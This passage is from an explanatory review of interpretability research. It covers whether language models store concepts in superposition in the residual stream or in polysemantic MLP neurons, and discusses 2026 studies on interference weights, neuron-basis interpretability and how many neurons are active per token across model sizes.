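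A linear reader can still recover the number, but only by using the direction of the first entry, which rises steadily with n. Suppose a dictionary contains a latent that points toward the vector for 95. Its dot product is 1.20 with 95, 0.80 with 5 (which has the same last digit), and −0.59 with 99. A larger reading from this latent means that a number is closer to 95 on the helix, not that the number is larger.

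## Whether large language models store concepts this way

If a language model has no more concepts than dimensions, and their representation vectors are independent, exact probe vectors exist and interference is avoidable. It therefore matters whether large models store more concepts than dimensions. Researchers argued about this in the autumn of 2026, but they often conflated superposition, in which the residual stream holds more concepts than it has dimensions, with the mixing of unrelated concepts in individual MLP neurons. A model could do either without the other.

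### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition.

In an earlier example with two neurons, "cat" lay along (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (0.8, −0.6). Both concepts excite the first neuron, so it is polysemantic. But two dimensions hold only two concepts here, so there is no superposition, and one dot product per concept recovers both magnitudes exactly. Olah's note on distributed representations treats this as a trivial case, because rotating the activations would give each concept its own neuron. The toy experiments showed that random starting weights can also produce polysemantic neurons in a network with more neurons than it needs.

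A residual stream can also hold more concepts than it has dimensions when no neuron is polysemantic. Suppose three neurons respond to red, green and blue, one color each, and each adds its color's vector, scaled by its activation, to a two-dimensional stream. If red and green have magnitude 2 and blue is absent, the neurons' activations are (2, 2, 0), which are the true magnitudes. The stream receives (1, 1.73), and its dot products with the color vectors are (1, 1, −2). A researcher who records only the stream therefore has to account for interference, which recording the neurons would avoid.

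### Counting concepts in the residual stream

The usual argument for superposition in the residual stream is that models represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents. More than ten million of them were active on real text, while a typical residual stream has a few thousand dimensions. The dictionary still missed much of the information stored in the model. The model could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them.

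Researchers choose the number of latents, which weakens this argument. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* calls this number a "knob" that sets how finely we see the model. An autoencoder with more latents will usually use many of them, regardless of how many concepts the model itself has. In the model that counts the characters in a line, ten latents covered a single quantity, and a larger autoencoder might have divided it among twenty.

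The missing boroughs don't prove much either, because a model could represent Hackney by combining "London", "district" and "east", without a separate vector for it. In Peng and colleagues' tests on embedding models, most directions reappeared in larger dictionaries. This suggests that the latents are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show how many there are in total.

Dictionary learning has also helped to blur the two questions, because it has been used on both neurons and the residual stream. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic used it on the MLP activations of a one-layer model because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. In 2024, Anthropic used it on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. A large dictionary is evidence about neurons in the first case and about the residual stream in the second.

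### Interference weights in a small transformer

Tokens can be counted without an autoencoder. Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and its residual stream has 256 dimensions, so there are 16 tokens per dimension.

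Turner and colleagues studied the model's *virtual weights*, each of which is the direct effect of one component on another through the stream. A virtual weight equals the dot product of the vector the first component adds and the vector the second one reads with, which is b_i · a_j in the formula for interference. The 16.8 million virtual weights between the possible input tokens and the possible next tokens all come from 8,192 vectors with 256 entries each, or about 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight separately, and improving one changes others. They call a virtual weight an *interference weight* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

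Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

To find such cases systematically, the team replaced the MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, plus a term for its errors, and expanded the whole model into 331 million virtual weights. They scored these weights in two ways:

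- *Effectiveness* is how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed.
- *Helpfulness* is how much the model's prediction error rises when the weight is removed. It is negative for a harmful weight.

For a weight w that directly connects an input token to a possible next token, effectiveness is approximately ½w²p(1 − p), averaged over the text, where p is the probability the model gives that next token. Positions without the input token count as zero. At one position, a weight of 3 toward a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045, while a weight of 1 toward a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 200 times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model have made its target very unlikely.

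The weight from "IN" to "utions", for example, is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". It is also harmful, because "utions" is never the right answer there and raising its probability takes probability away from better answers. When the team sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

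Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a latent that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights led to tokens in Arabic script. The largest weights for a latent that responds to Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters and were useful. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, and in each of the six groups of weights, the best helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

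Most virtual weights have little effect on the model's prediction error, which was about 3.33 nats at the end of training. Removing the least effective 70% raised the error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm was only 8% of the total benefit. But 47.6% of the sampled weights helped on average, so removing interference still leaves many weights to interpret. The team suspects that a better choice of components would give a simpler description.

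This is the most direct evidence so far that a trained transformer has interference in its residual stream. The "utions" example needs no learned dictionary, so a dictionary error can't explain it. The earlier paper *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* showed the effect only in a network trained to imitate a known set of connections.

The model is tiny, however, and even at this size, measuring helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation. Training also stopped while the error was still falling, so some harmful weights might have disappeared with more training. The experiment covers only tokens, which are the model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show how many concepts the middle layers of a large model hold.

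The overlap between two directions is also a poor guide to how much damage it causes, because other parts of the model can correct the error. When "IN" raises the score of "utions", other paths through the model lower it again. A single dot product doesn't include these corrections, so an overlap that is harmless to the model can still make a researcher's measurement inaccurate.

### The case for reading neurons directly

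Early results for neurons in language models were discouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that described the cat and car neuron. *Zoom In* also showed a car detector whose output seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, and took this as a sign that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

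Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%, with the same network size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

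If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, other neurons may help to separate their magnitudes. But if a network has only a general concept of a car, nobody can read off separate magnitudes for taxis and sports cars, because the network never computed them.

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *poles* have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and Cammarata counts poles rather than neurons because each sign may have its own meaning. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how far down the range of activations one looks. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

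Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A chain of associations connects these inputs, but a higher activation doesn't mean more of any single property that they all share.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) report more detailed measurements from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons of each MLP block into groups called experts. For each token, a component called the router picks only some of the experts to use. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

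The team also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

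The 73% figure is more informative about reading magnitudes than the 95% figure. Random text rarely contains a given concept, so it is possible to recognize the right passages while knowing little about how strongly the neuron responds to each one. A simulation has to predict the activation on each token, but it covers only strong activations, and the team found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range.

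These results are evidence against concepts sharing neurons, but they leave open superposition in the residual stream. If cats and cars shared a neuron, both should excite it strongly, so strong activations that consistently come from one concept are evidence against sharing. Interference in the residual stream would mostly cause weak false activations, which could occur even if the strong activations are consistent.

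In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the latents of sparse autoencoders. They used this to trace how a model produces an output through its neurons, without a learned dictionary. Sparsity makes this tracing practical, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning, since a polysemantic neuron could belong to one small circuit for cats and another for cars.

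### What a neuron adds to the stream

The studies above look mainly at when neurons fire or how many matter. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) instead examines what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, which links two subjects that otherwise look unrelated.

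A neuron always adds the same vector. If that vector were the sum of the representation vectors for cats and cars, the neuron would add some of the car vector whenever it responded to a cat. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Checking what a neuron adds is a stricter test than checking which inputs it responds to, because unrelated inputs can share an output for a good reason.

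The result depends on the method used to identify the concepts in a neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic developed to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects later layers, averaged over many positions in the text. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 update that some positions contribute very noisy estimates, which corrupt the average. If the lens misses a second concept in a neuron's output, that concept would not be counted.

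Shone and Dunlap also tested facts by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, one neuron may supply only part of a concept's magnitude. Suppose three neurons add the representation vector for "John" with activations of 2, 1 and 0.5. The vector's magnitude in the stream is then 3.5, but a researcher who records only the first neuron gets 2.

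The activation is also a nonlinear function of the stream. Each neuron in these models takes two dot products with the stream, applies a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU to one of them, and multiplies the results. If both dot products equal a concept's magnitude, a magnitude of 2 gives an activation of about 3.5, and a magnitude of 4 gives about 15.7, which is about 4.5 times as large. The activation exactly measures how much of its own vector the neuron adds to the stream, but not how much of the concept was there beforehand.

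Neurons can still be useful detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

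### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The test measured how many of its strongest neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

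In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
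| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 92.2% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also excluded an expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai counted it, the model kept about 18%, rather than 7.8%, of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowered that share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

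These numbers measure how much there is to explain on each token. They don't show that neurons are polysemantic, because a model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one clear meaning. Testing Cammarata's 90% estimate would require labeling neurons, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

Interference also prevents anyone from recovering every neuron's activation from the residual stream. If 286,000 neurons added vectors of equal strength in random directions to a stream of 5,000 dimensions, the interference in the reading of any one neuron would be about 7.6 times as large as the signal, by the formula √(k/d). So if later layers can read the stream, the neurons' contributions must be very unequal, or many neurons must add to the same concepts. The number of active neurons is therefore a poor estimate of k, the number of active concepts.

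A separate check suggests the router makes neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly French text to one expert, neurons in that expert will seem to respond only to French, partly because they receive little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

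Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026), notes that one purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate problematic behavior in situations outside the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may fail on unusual text, just as a probe can fail on unfamiliar combinations of concepts.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

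In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (November 2026), Linda Linsefors expects a typical transformer to have something like superposition in its residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons for the claim.

One possibility is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the blocks' neurons do. The blocks together have far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, which supports this. Each block needs neurons only for what it computes itself, while the stream has to carry whatever any later block will use.

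This shows that the pressure on neurons is lower, though some may remain. A model may know more facts than it has neurons, a problem that Linsefors also raises. Combinations of neurons could solve this, since a thousand neurons can form almost 500,000 pairs. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that models recall facts through several neurons with related meanings. For instance, the "John" neuron contributes to at least two facts without representing two unrelated concepts.

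Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. In the earlier example, 100 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions produced interference of about 0.16. If each of 50 blocks added an independent error of that size and nothing removed it, the total would be about 0.16 × √50 = 1.1, more than the signal from a concept at magnitude 1. Neurons that each read one concept can remove most of this noise at every layer, because a threshold of 0.5 blocks nearly all the false readings. Filtering is harder when many concepts share a neuron, because no single threshold suits them all.

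The calculation makes the argument plausible, but it assumes that errors build up without being corrected. Small networks can also share neurons when training rewards it, as in the earlier experiment with 50 neurons and 100 inputs. That network had only one layer of neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that sharing would work in a network with 50 layers.

A network might instead correct the errors as it goes, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. No experiment described here settles the point. Correcting errors takes neurons that could do other work, and iterative decoding also needs somewhere to store its estimates. However, Turner and colleagues' model works despite many harmful weights because other paths outweigh them. This form of correction takes few resources, although it acts on the model's output rather than on shared neurons.

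The last reason is that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, found fewer active parts in MLP blocks than there are neurons. If many unrelated computations shared neurons, we would expect more parts than neurons. But this argument has the same weakness as counting latents, because the number of parts depends on the method. A method that merges related computations or misses rare ones will find too few.

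If Linsefors is right, the best place to measure a concept's magnitude may be at the neurons that write the concept to the residual stream, before it mixes with everything else there. A researcher would have to find all of those neurons and add up their contributions, and the total would still omit any part of the concept that came from attention layers or the original token.
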